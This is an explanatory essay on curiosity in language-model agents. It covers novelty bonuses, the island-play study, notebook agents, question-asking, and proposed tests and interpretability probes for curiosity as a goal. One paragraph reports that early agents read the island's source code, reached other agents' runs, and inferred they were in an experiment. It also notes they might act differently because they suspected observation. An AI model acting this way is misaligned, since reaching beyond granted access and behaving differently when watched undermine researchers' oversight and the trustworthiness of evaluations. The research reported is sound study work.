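Other methods do pay language models a bonus, such as the perplexity bonus of Curiosity-Driven Exploration. If the model gave the n pieces of its response the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

With three pieces at probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. A response with more predictable pieces would score closer to 1. A bonus for higher perplexity can make a model's attempts at a problem more varied, which may help training find solutions the model would otherwise rarely produce. This is exploration by the training process rather than information-seeking by the agent.

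A bonus for finding unusual documents is closer to a reward for seeking information. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested such a bonus on an agent that answers questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding that director's nationality. The main version of the agent earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other version could earn an extra 0.1 if no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs.

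With 64 attempts per question, the agent rewarded only for correct answers solved 81 of the 100 hardest test questions at least once, compared with 77 for the original model. With a single attempt, it scored 34%, slightly below the original's 36%. This training didn't narrow the agent's searches to a few repeated ones. It used about 45 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the original model and 15 for a model trained to imitate expert searches.

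The version with the bonus solved 78 questions, but a fault on the researchers' computers stopped its training at step 700 of 1,000. The version without the bonus had also solved only 78 at step 850, so the result doesn't show that the bonus did harm. Zhai and colleagues call the comparison indicative and plan to repeat it. For now, it suggests only that the agent didn't need a bonus to improve.

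The design of this bonus also gives some reason to doubt that it would help much. If two attempts at a question each retrieve only the two paragraphs they need, neither earns the bonus, but an attempt that also retrieves an irrelevant paragraph may earn it.

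## What do language-model agents do when they are given no task?

A language model normally stops after each reply until it receives another message, so researchers who want to observe an agent without a task have to build something that keeps it running. This setup can also influence what the agent does, which makes it hard to tell how much of the behaviour is spontaneous.

### Thirty hours on an island

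In the most detailed study so far, *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put the programming assistant Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7, in control of a body on a simulated island. They ran thirteen copies separately for thirty hours each.

The island has platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The tallest platform is called the Spire. The agent reads a text description of every object's position, size and shape, and has six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. There is no score and no way to win. The agent isn't told that the rock produces new cubes when it hits something hard enough, but it can discover this.

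Every hour, a program restores the island to its starting state and restarts the agent without its earlier conversation, keeping only a folder of files. The agent logs events in one file and records knowledge and techniques in another. The model's weights never change, so the agent can keep what it learns from one hour to the next only through these files.

The agents stacked cubes, climbed platforms, laid out letters and pictures on the ground, and invented sports. One placed the ring on a platform as a basketball hoop and later arranged cubes as bowling pins. Another jumped from cube to cube around a monument it had built, trying not to touch the ground. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the latest in its thirtieth.

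The researchers argue that this behaviour has four signs of play. The agents made up their own rules, returned to old activities in new forms, treated objects as something else, and seemed to do things for their own sake.

Some agents became repetitive. Agent 9 spent the second half of its run arranging the same cubes, rock and ring in a different pattern every hour. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, each time choosing a shape that wasn't on its list of earlier figures. A count-based bonus would also steer an agent away from what it has already done. But arranging twelve cubes as a sailboat instead of a butterfly teaches an agent very little about the island, so these agents were seeking variety more than information.

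At other times, the agents did nothing. Agent 9 built a spiral galaxy out of cubes, wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and then answered each automatic prompt to continue with a single full stop.

### Experiments on the island's physics

The best evidence of information-seeking comes from agents that tested how the island works. In its sixth hour, agent 1 jumped and threw a block straight up. It expected the block to rise to about 26 units, but the block reached 32. The agent suspected that a thrown block picks up some of the thrower's speed. Before testing this, it wrote down a prediction that a block thrown while falling should not go as high. The block it threw while falling reached 16.3, compared with 19.6 for an earlier throw while standing.

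The island's code shows that the agent was right. The velocity of a thrown object is:

v_object = s·d + 6u + 0.35·v_body

Here s is the chosen speed (at most 10), d is the direction of the throw, u is straight up, and v_body is the velocity of the agent's body. A block thrown straight up at full speed leaves at 10 + 6 = 16 if the agent is standing, 19.5 if the agent is rising at a speed of 10, and 12.5 if the agent is falling at that speed. Since height depends on the square of the speed, the rising agent's block would go about 49% higher than the standing agent's, and the falling agent's would go about 39% less high.

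Six of the thirteen agents discovered this effect and tested it. The researchers didn't know about it, because another AI system had added the rule while writing the island's code. The agents therefore couldn't have picked it up from hints the researchers left in the instructions.

Cloos and colleagues chose agent 1's experiment as a good example, but the agents were often less careful. Agent 1 later called 0.10 seconds the best delay between jumping and throwing, although it hadn't tried anything shorter. An agent also concluded that the ring flies further than other objects because its shape is more aerodynamic, but the island has no aerodynamics.

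Agent 10 did catch one of its own mistakes. It had recorded 50 cycles of juggling two blocks, then noticed that all 50 had taken only 2.4 seconds, while a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come back down. It had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It withdrew the record, added a delay to its program, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

### What the agents learned

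After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared these agents with thirteen otherwise identical ones with blank memory files.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours on the island | Agents with no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two (at most 16) | 2 of 13 built more than two (at most 6) |
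| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building more requires making new cubes with the rock. To test whether the agents' notes caused the improvement, the researchers deleted every mention of this technique from agent 2's files. The agent then built two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other goals didn't change.

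They also deleted agent 1's notes on throwing during a jump. The agent then took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up and putting them down, which is slower but more reliable.

Some notes were false. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Once the researchers removed this belief, the agent built taller towers. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping is useless for climbing and advised itself not to waste time trying. Other agents climbed by jumping, but agent 12 never got onto a platform, either in its thirty hours or in the later tests. In Austin and colleagues' bandit problems, agents with misleading labels failed in much the same way.

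These tests are good evidence that the notes affected performance, although each deletion used a single agent's files, with five runs per goal. They don't show that free play is a better way to learn than deliberate practice. Testing that would require a third group that spent thirty hours on the island with instructions to practise building or study the physics.

One of the inexperienced agents also made a useful discovery after it thought it had finished. It built two towers, concluded that this was the maximum, and then looked for things it hadn't tried. After moving the rock, it noticed an extra cube, so it threw the rock to see whether more would appear. It ended up with at least five towers, but would have stopped at two if it had explored only as much as the task seemed to require.

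### How spontaneous was it?

The agents did receive instructions, although Digital Trends reported that they weren't given any on what to do next. Nobody told them to build towers or play basketball, but the main prompt told each agent to adopt the persona in a file called SOUL.md. The file includes the sentences "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." and describes the agent as loving to explore and learn new things. Cloos and colleagues write in one caption that they asked the agent "to be curious and to explore", although elsewhere they stress that they didn't prompt it to experiment or play.

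The agents often ended their turns, and each time a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Even with this message, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of idling, which is partly why the researchers introduced the hourly restarts.

The agents' persistence was therefore not spontaneous, but their choice of activities might have been. To test this, the researchers ran five more agents without the persona file and cut the added prompt to directions for reaching the island and a statement that the folder persists between sessions. After thirty hours, the agents' notes showed no clear difference in the range of activities.

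This result makes it unlikely that the persona file was necessary for the variety of activities. However, the comparison includes only five runs without the file. It also checks only whether each agent ever recorded an activity from a fixed list, so it could miss a change in how long or how eagerly the agents explored.

The researchers left the other settings unchanged, so these agents presumably still received the message telling them to do whatever they wanted. The agents also still had the blank memory files, which came with advice such as marking uncertain claims as hypotheses and noting what would confirm or refute them. An agent that reads this advice at the start of every session has, in effect, been told to think like an experimenter. The ablation (removing one part to see what changes) can rule out the persona file as a necessary cause, but not the rest of the prompt.

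Another comparison kept the persona file and changed the model. Five agents used GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and five used Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten agents recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting and working on their files.

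An AI judge found an average of 38 episodes of play per run for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5. So describing the persona as curious and easily bored was not enough to produce the Claude agents' behaviour. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, though, because each model ran inside a different company's assistant, with its own tools and default instructions.

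Comparisons between Claude models avoid this problem. Cloos and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the island for ten hours each. Over that period, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on each of the four signs of play, and Sonnet scored in between. Three of the Opus agents had discovered by then that a thrown block inherits the thrower's speed, but none of the Haiku or Sonnet agents had. More capable models may play more because they can manage more complicated activities. For example, an agent needs to stack cubes reliably to invent many games with towers.

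In some early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from the rest of the computer, agents went looking for information they weren't meant to find. Some read the island's source code, and some came across other agents' runs and began to interact with them. Others worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were part of an experiment, and started writing notes about what it was testing. This is arguably better evidence of unprompted information-seeking than the games are, since nothing in the island's design led to it. It also raises the possibility that an agent acts curious because it has guessed that someone is studying its curiosity. Isolation removed the obvious clues, but a model may still find an island with twelve cubes and no task suspicious.

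Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed by the study but wanted more evidence about the cognitive functions behind the behaviour. According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, she told MIT Technology Review that the models might really be playing, but that the paper doesn't show that they are. Cloos and colleagues describe their account as behavioural and don't claim to know what mechanisms produce the play or whether the agents enjoy it.

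### Agents with nothing but a notebook

In September 2025, a year before the island study, a researcher at TU Wien tried a much barer setup in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), running six models three times each. The agents had no world to explore, but they could store notes and message a human operator, who replied briefly. Whenever an agent finished a response, a program restarted it with everything it had written so far, for ten cycles in total.

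Each agent was told in its prompt that it had no task and could do what it wanted. But the prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose for itself what to explore. As on the island, the agents had a suggestion about how to behave, even without a task.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project and worked through it, some ran experiments on their own behaviour, and others wrote philosophy about their own nature. The table shows how many runs followed each pattern.

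| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one project, o3 studied how ants find routes and then proposed a search algorithm in which a "negative pheromone" marks paths to avoid. It wrote a program to test the idea but could not run it, so it worked through the steps in text and predicted that the algorithm would do well. The algorithm may be new, but o3 made no observation that could have shown that prediction to be wrong.

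A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes instead. It concluded that it couldn't predict its exact actions and planned to predict only the general type of action next time. The experiment was small, but it gave the agent new information, which the agent used to change its plan.

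Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy. In one run, it began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced, and applied the puzzle to its own identity.

Szeider suggests that training gave GPT-5 and o3 a strong bias towards completing tasks, so they invent one when given none. The consistency of these models is striking, but each had only three runs, and Szeider used settings that keep randomness in the output low, which should make repeated runs somewhat similar. Low randomness can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 ran at the lowest setting and still produced all three patterns.

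The operator probably also influenced some runs. When the Opus agent asked what winning would mean in their exchanges, the operator replied that this wasn't an infinite game because the operator was mortal. The agent then wrote at length about how limits create meaning.

The setup may also explain why so many agents wrote about themselves, since they had little else to examine. On the island, which had objects to handle, Opus 4.7 spent most of its time on them. It's a later model, so we can't be sure that the surroundings caused the difference, but Claude models don't always introspect when they have no task.

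The agents in both studies often described themselves as fascinated, excited or drawn to something. Szeider's results suggest treating such statements with caution. He asked all six models to read the history of a run as if it were their own, then rate how much conscious experience they had from 1 to 10. Ratings of the same history could range from 1 to 9 depending on the model. A model's descriptions of its inner life seem to depend a lot on how its developers trained it to discuss the subject.

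### Questions in conversation

In a chat, a curious language model might be expected to ask questions. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) tested this with 70 statements that invite a follow-up question, such as one about a guest who walked straight into the host's kitchen. They told LLaMA-3-8b, a small model from 2024, that it was a "CURIOUS agent" interested in cultural awareness, but did not tell it to ask anything. They then measured its "curiosity rate", the share of replies in which it asked for information.

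With only the prompt, the model never asked a question. The researchers then trained two versions on questions that people had posted online, each preceded by an invented remark that could have led to it. The version with an adapter, a small set of added weights, asked a question in 75% of cases. The version in which training changed all of the model's weights did so in 20%. This second version often wrote that it was interested in something and then continued with statements. The two versions were trained on partly different data, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better.

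In this case, the model asked questions after being trained on human questions, but not when it was simply called curious. However, the training examples were remarks followed by questions, so the model may have learned only that a question is the right kind of reply. The curiosity rate can't distinguish this habit from an interest in the answer, because the test ended after one exchange and the model never had to use what it was told.

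In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) studied the questions in four public collections of conversations. They counted a question as "curiosity-oriented" if it explored gaps in knowledge, causes, assumptions, alternatives, other people's perspectives or hypothetical cases. Between 17% and 28% of the questions qualified, depending on the collection. The others mostly helped with the task or kept the conversation going, for example by asking whether the user wanted the model to continue. An AI judge classified the questions, and people who checked a sample agreed with it 92% of the time on whether a question was curiosity-oriented.

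These figures are shares of the questions, so they don't measure how often replies contain questions. A model could have a high share even if only one in a thousand of its replies contained a question. The conversations also come mostly from older models, and people wrote the assistant's replies in one of the four collections.

This definition of curiosity also doesn't match information-seeking. "What assumptions are you making?" counts as curiosity-oriented, although a tutor can ask it for the student's benefit without needing the answer. The definition excludes "What topic should this be about?", which the model asks because it lacks information it needs. Borah and colleagues state that they measure behaviour in conversation, not an inner state, and much of what they measure is whether a question encourages the *user* to explore.

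Their experiment with 50 participants suggests one reason why models may ask few such questions. Participants compared a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question. They usually preferred the direct answer, even though the curiosity-oriented question more often made them want to keep thinking about the topic. Developers who train a model on people's preferences could therefore teach it to ask fewer questions without intending to make it less curious.

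### Where the behaviour could come from

Human text is an obvious source of these behaviours. Agents came up with basketball on the island because they had learned about it from people's writing. Constellations, memorials and the habit of stating a hypothesis before testing it came from the same source. Szeider also considers human text the most plausible explanation of his agents' behaviour. Cloos and colleagues argue that repeating memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, since their agents learned facts about a new world and used them later. Both can be right, because a model can learn from people how to investigate and then find out something that no person has written down.

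Every model in these experiments learned from human text, so none of the experiments can remove its influence. But human text alone doesn't easily explain why the models differ so much. In Szeider's study, GPT-5 always worked on projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always wrote philosophy, though both were presumably trained on many of the same books and websites. The difference could come partly from the texts their developers chose and partly from later training.

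Some of that later training teaches agents to do tasks. A programming assistant learns to inspect its surroundings, try things, read the results and keep notes because this helps it write working software. When it has no software to write, it may do the same with whatever is available. This would explain why agents on the island wrote scripts to lay out patterns and labelled their findings as verified. Their curiosity would be a habit left over from training, much as an agent trained with a bonus may keep opening doors after the bonus is gone.

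Developers can also train for curiosity as part of a model's character. In *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic describes training Claude for traits that include curiosity. The model writes several replies to a message, ranks them by how well they fit a list of desired traits, and is then trained towards the replies it ranked highest. In its constitution for Claude (January 2026), which sets out the character and values it wants the model to have, Anthropic again includes curiosity and hopes that Claude will be able to play where appropriate. A Claude agent that makes up games on an island and calls itself curious is therefore behaving as Anthropic intended, with or without a persona file.

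Character training rewards a model for appearing curious, since the ranking depends on what the model writes. Bonuses for novelty or surprise depend instead on what the agent encounters. A model could do well in character training by expressing interest in a subject without looking anything up. It might also learn to investigate, because a reply that follows up on a puzzle fits the trait better than one that only calls the puzzle fascinating.

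Character training could explain the island results, since the Claude agents stayed active in as many ways without the persona file, and other companies' models did less even with it. But task training or differences in ability could also explain them. If character training were enough by itself, we might expect Haiku and Sonnet to play about as much as Opus, unless Anthropic trained them to have a different character. A cleaner test would put the same model on the island before and after its character training, with no persona file and no message urging it to continue.

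## How could a test show that curiosity is a learned goal?

The earlier example offered a choice between a known option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an unknown one that has a 30% chance of always giving 1 and otherwise gives nothing. With ten turns, an agent that cares only about reward tries the unknown option first and then keeps whichever is better. An agent that also values finding out for its own sake would do the same, so we could watch thousands of these games without learning which agent we had.

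### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the set of all reward functions (rules that give a reward for each state or action) that make a given policy optimal. That set always contains more than one function. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

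Changing the agent's situation removes some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents whose choices are partly random but favour higher returns. They show that observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, helps. A lower discount factor works much like a shorter horizon, and in our example the two agents can behave differently when only one or two turns are left. But this approach assumes that we know how the agent turns its rewards into choices.

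Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

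If an agent tries the unknown option on its very last turn, three explanations fit the behaviour. It may value finding out and plan well. It may value only the payoff and plan badly, for instance by overlooking that no turns are left. Or it may hate finding out and always do the opposite of what it wants, though this is implausible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the silly explanations by preferring simple ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. One of the simplest explanations is that the agent has no goal and just follows its policy, which is more or less what we mean by a habit. A contrived programming language could make any explanation the shortest, so they limit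 their argument to "reasonable" languages.

More observation won't help either, because their argument already assumes an observer who knows the whole policy. They conclude that we need assumptions observation can't supply, such as a view of what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on them.

The theorem is less discouraging for artificial agents than it sounds, because it doesn't take into account that we may know how an agent was trained and can look inside its network. We can also state our assumptions openly, and a test can then rule out some explanations for anyone who accepts them. For example, if an agent answers correctly when we ask how many turns are left, we might assume that it hasn't overlooked the deadline.

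### What five explanations predict

Earlier sections gave five explanations for why an agent explores. It could have a terminal goal of knowing things, or an instrumental goal of getting information that helps with something else. It could be exploring out of a habit from training, or because it is playing an inquisitive persona. Or the exploration could be a by-product of how it learns, as with the single-goal agents that went wherever the surroundings resembled the goal. The table shows what we should expect under each explanation if we change the situation and the agent understands the change.

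| Change | Terminal goal | Instrumental goal | Habit | Persona | By-product of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the information useless | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues if the character would | Continues |
| Charge for it | Pays up to some price | Pays only what it is worth for the other goal | Price matters little | Pays what the character would | Price matters little |
| Offer unlearnable noise | Loses interest after recognising it | Ignores it | Watches if it resembles something useful in training | Reacts as the character would | Depends on the mechanism |
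| Shorten the horizon | Continues to the last turn | Explores less, and not at all on the last turn | No change | Little change | No change |
| Remove persona wording | No change | No change | No change | Explores less, if the prompt supplied the persona | No change |
| Change surface cues | Follows the information | Follows the information | Follows the old cues | Follows what would interest the character | Depends on the mechanism |

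None of these changes separates all five explanations. Making the information useless singles out the instrumental goal but doesn't distinguish the other four explanations from each other. Noise is most useful for finding out what kind of terminal goal an agent has, because an agent whose goal is novelty or surprise, rather than knowledge, should keep watching it.

A curious persona is especially hard to distinguish from a terminal goal. Deleting "you are naturally curious" from a prompt removes only a persona that the prompt supplied, not one that developers trained into the model. We could instead tell the model to play someone incurious, such as a bored clerk. If it stops exploring, we learn little, since a person who loves finding things out could also play a bored clerk. If it still gives up reward for useless information, that would be better evidence that its interest doesn't come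 from the persona.

Prompts for such a test should differ only in how they describe the character. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), a study of language models that work in groups, one prompt tells a model to be curious about the other agents' perspectives and to ask exactly one question, while the matched prompt tells it to review their reasoning and not to ask a question. This is a sensible way to study what asking questions does for a group, but because the prompts also specify whether to ask, the comparison can't show whether describing a model as curious makes it ask more.

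Researchers should test surface cues separately, because these cues may be enough to produce well-timed questions. In a small follow-up to their study of conversations, Borah and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which curiosity-oriented questions people would find useful. Classifiers that used only the type of request, or only the words in the request and the question, did better than always guessing the more common answer. A model could therefore learn from wording when people will find such a question useful, without any interest in the reply.

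### The last turn

The simplest way to make information useless is to offer it on the last turn. An agent that cares only about reward should then choose the known option, which gives a reward of 0.5, over the unknown option, which gives 0.3 on average. An agent that also values finding out, by an amount v, should choose the unknown option only if 0.3 + v is greater than 0.5, which means v must be greater than 0.2.

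We can measure v by varying k, the payoff of the known option, since the agent should choose the unknown option whenever v is greater than k − 0.3. If it chooses the unknown option when k is 0.5 but not when k is 0.6, it values finding out at between 0.2 and 0.3. An agent that chooses the known option when k is 0.5 may still be curious. For example, if it values finding out at 0.1, it should choose the unknown option when we lower k to 0.35.

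With two turns left, a value of only 0.05 would be enough to make the agent try the unknown option. This makes the test more sensitive but harder to interpret, because a small error in the agent's estimate has the same effect. An agent that cares only about reward would also try the option if it thought the option had a 34% chance of being good, instead of 30%. On the last turn, it would have to think the chance was above 50%.

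An agent can pass the last-turn test without being curious. It may like risk, since only the unknown option offers a chance of getting 1. Or it may have learned a habit of taking whatever it hasn't tried. Training could have produced this habit if every episode had at least three turns, because the agent would never have reached the last turn with an option still untried, and so would never have learned to make an exception there.

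A second test separates these cases. We tell the agent that we will reveal the reward the unknown option would have given, whichever option it takes. An agent that wants to know can now take the 0.5 and still find out. An agent with the habit should still take the unknown option because it's untried, and so should an agent that likes risk. If an agent takes the unknown option 70% of the time in the first test, a drop to 20% in the second would mean that most of its preference was for the information, while a drop to 65% would mean that very little of it was.

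This test works only if the agent believes the promise of later information, so the agent should first play some practice rounds in which we keep that promise. Even then, some agents may ignore the promise simply because they are bad at using such statements.

We can also design the test so that the agent learns about the unknown option only by not choosing it. Suppose the known option pays 0.2 and comes with a report on what the unknown option would have paid. The unknown option still pays 0.3 on average, but the payoff goes into an account the agent can't see. An agent that wants reward should now take the unknown option, and so should one that likes risk or has a habit of trying new things. An agent that values finding out at more than 0.1 should take the known option.

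An agent could still pass this test because of a different habit. It might choose the known option because it learned to collect reports when they were useful in training. We can check for this by changing the form of the information from reports to files, sounds or a view through a door. Each time the agent passes with a form it never saw in training, a habit becomes a less likely explanation, although no form rules it out completely.

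### Monkeys and people who choose useless information

Experimenters have used similar tests on animals for decades. In the monkey experiment described at the start, two coloured targets stood for the two gambles. One colour led to a symbol that showed how big the coming drink would be, and the other to a meaningless symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other monkey almost always chose it.

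Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, also tested whether the information had a practical use. A monkey that knows a big drink is coming might tense its cheeks and enjoy the water more. In a second task, another symbol always revealed the size of the drink well before the water arrived, so the monkeys had time to prepare whichever colour they chose. They still preferred to find out immediately.

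The experimenters then swapped the meanings of the two colours, and both monkeys switched to the newly informative one. This is the best evidence against a habit, because both colours still led to the same amount of water on average, so a monkey that had merely learned to look at one colour had no reason to change. But the monkeys had many trials to learn the new meaning. Information apparently worked as a reward that could retrain them, which is a little different from showing that they already represented knowledge as a goal.

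It's also uncertain what the monkeys found rewarding. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* offers an explanation based on the pleasure of anticipating a reward. Suppose a big drink and a small one are equally likely, and waiting is worth 0.3 to a monkey that knows the big one is coming, 0 if it knows the small one is coming, and 0.1 if it doesn't know. Finding out is then worth 0.15 on average, so the monkey should prefer it to waiting without knowing, even if it places no value on knowledge. Testing monkeys with unpleasant outcomes could help separate the two explanations, because a monkey that wants to know would still have reason to find out which outcome is coming, while one that only enjoys anticipating good things would have less.

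Some people, though perhaps not most, will also pay for information they can't use. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 180 people acted as students. School A was worth 30 Australian dollars, and school B was worth either 40 or 10, with equal odds. Participants could pay to learn school B's value before the schools were assigned.

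If a participant can choose freely between the schools, this information is worth 5 dollars. Without it, the best choice is school A, because B is worth only 25 dollars on average. The information lets the participant gain 10 dollars half the time by switching to B. If school A is available only half the time, the information is worth 2.50 dollars. If A is never available, the participant goes to B regardless, so the information is worth nothing.

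About 17% of the participants were still willing to pay for information when their chance of getting into school A was zero. Artemov and Pan use the amount they would pay as a measure of curiosity. They found that participants who would pay a dollar more in this case would also pay about 44 cents more for information in another part of the experiment, where it could be useful. The prices were real because one randomly chosen round determined what each person earned.

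Some of these people may have been confused rather than curious. Artemov and Pan report that participants often responded badly to admission chances, even when told them directly. Those who paid more for useless information also strayed further from the best price when information was useful. We would expect this of people who misunderstood the task, but also of people who liked finding out. Asking participants beforehand whether the information could change what they earned would help distinguish confusion from curiosity, and we could ask a language model the same question.

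### Giving the test to language models

The Horizon Task, a well-known experiment on people that Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, includes a version of the last turn. A player chooses between two slot machines. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) explains that the player first makes some choices under instruction, which may show one result from one machine and three from the other, or two from each. The player then gets either one free choice or six. With only one, the player has no later choice in which to use what they learn.

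Researchers compare the first free choice in the two kinds of game. Suppose that, when both machines have given equally good results so far, a player picks the less familiar one 40% of the time in games with one free choice and 60% of the time in games with six. The increase is evidence of instrumental curiosity. If the player picks it 60% of the time in both, usefulness doesn't explain the preference, which could instead come from terminal curiosity, habit or a liking for uncertain payoffs.

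*CogBench* (2024) uses the task to measure whether language models let uncertainty guide their exploration or just choose at random some of the time. *S1CogBench* (2026) includes it among 24 psychological tasks, with one version in which a model predicts what people did and another in which it plays for itself. Much of a test for terminal curiosity could come from these benchmarks, but it would also have to make the player give something up to get information, and include a condition in which the player gets the information whatever it chooses. Researchers don't seem to have published a test of this kind on language-model agents.

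Points in a prompt are only text, and a language model may not have learned to pursue them. Giving up 0.2 points to see what the unknown option holds may therefore be no sacrifice, a problem that hardly arises with thirsty monkeys. We should first check that the model reliably takes 0.5 points over a gamble worth 0.3 when neither choice reveals anything. A goal the model has demonstrably learned to pursue, such as finishing a programming task within a limited number of commands, would be better still. The test could then let the model use one of its last commands on a file that can't help.

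Language models' training data also includes descriptions of experiments like these. A model that recognises one may imitate a curious participant, or a rational one. We can make this less likely by disguising the choice as ordinary work, but we can't easily confirm that the model didn't recognise the experiment.

### Looking inside the network

Studying an agent's internal activity can provide evidence that more behavioural tests can't. Suppose an agent passes every version of the last-turn test. If we could find and weaken its representation of how much it would learn from an option, we could see whether it loses interest in the unknown option while its payoff estimates stay the same. If it did, that would show that the prospect of learning affects the choice directly.

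Finding the representation is only the first step. In Mikulik and colleagues' bandit experiments, an optimal explorer's counts were often about as easy to recover from an untrained network's memory as from a trained one's. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler components, to examine how a language model processes uncertainty and other quantities that matter for exploration. But a component that varies with uncertainty may not influence what the model does next.

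*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) illustrates the difference. A language model's uncertainty about the next word varies from moment to moment, and can be measured by the entropy of its output. The researchers found an internal representation of this entropy and altered it across its full range, from 0 to 0.93 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the representation controlled the output, the output's entropy should have changed by about as much, but it changed by only 0.04 nats in a chat and 0.06 in web text. When they altered the model's representation of surprise instead, the output's entropy changed by roughly the expected amount. The model contained both representations, but only the one of surprise had much effect on its output.

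*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap. The researchers trained a small network to estimate how firmly a language model was committed to its next action, using the model's activity while it reasoned. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values on new examples. The researchers then tried to push the model towards a particular action by adding a direction associated with that action to the model's activity. This produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size.

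The paper warns that this doesn't prove the representation has no influence. The researchers altered only certain layers and directions, and they had no direction known to change this model's actions, so they couldn't check that their method could change them at all. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) had more success with something closer to exploration. When people or models list items from a category, they tend to stay with related items for a while and then switch, for example from pets to farm animals. The researchers found a direction in the activity that came before a switch, and added it while the model was producing its list:

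h_new = h + s · r · d

Here h is the activity at one layer, d is the direction, r is the average size of the activity at that layer, and s sets the strength and sign of the push. Positive pushes generally made the models switch more, while negative pushes had a less consistent effect. Both effects depended on the model and the layer.

This is good evidence that a language model can have something like a dial for moving on to new things. But a model that lists animals gets no new information from the world by switching, so the dial could control variety and not the desire to know. Turning it up and down during the last-turn test, including the version where the agent finds out either way, could help distinguish the two. A dial for variety should make the agent choose the unknown option more often in both versions, whereas a dial for wanting to know should do so mainly when choosing that option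 is the only way to find out.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 neurons in the monkeys that they took to be dopamine neurons, which are important for learning from reward. Neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information. The difference between their responses to the prospect of information and to the prospect of none was larger in the monkey that preferred information more strongly. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when the preference was stronger. This suggests that the brain treats information somewhat like water. However, the experimenters only recorded the neurons, so the study doesn't show whether changing their activity would have changed the monkeys' choices.

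### What would count as having the goal?

Even with all of these results for one agent, people could still disagree about whether curiosity was one of its goals, because they use different standards.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having them. We say that a chess program wants to protect its queen because this predicts its moves far better than anything we could work out from its circuits. On this view, an agent that gives up reward to gain knowledge across a wide range of situations wants to know things, and there is no further fact to discover inside it. A persona's curiosity would count too, as long as the model keeps up the persona. Dennett also accepted that two descriptions might predict equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which one is right.

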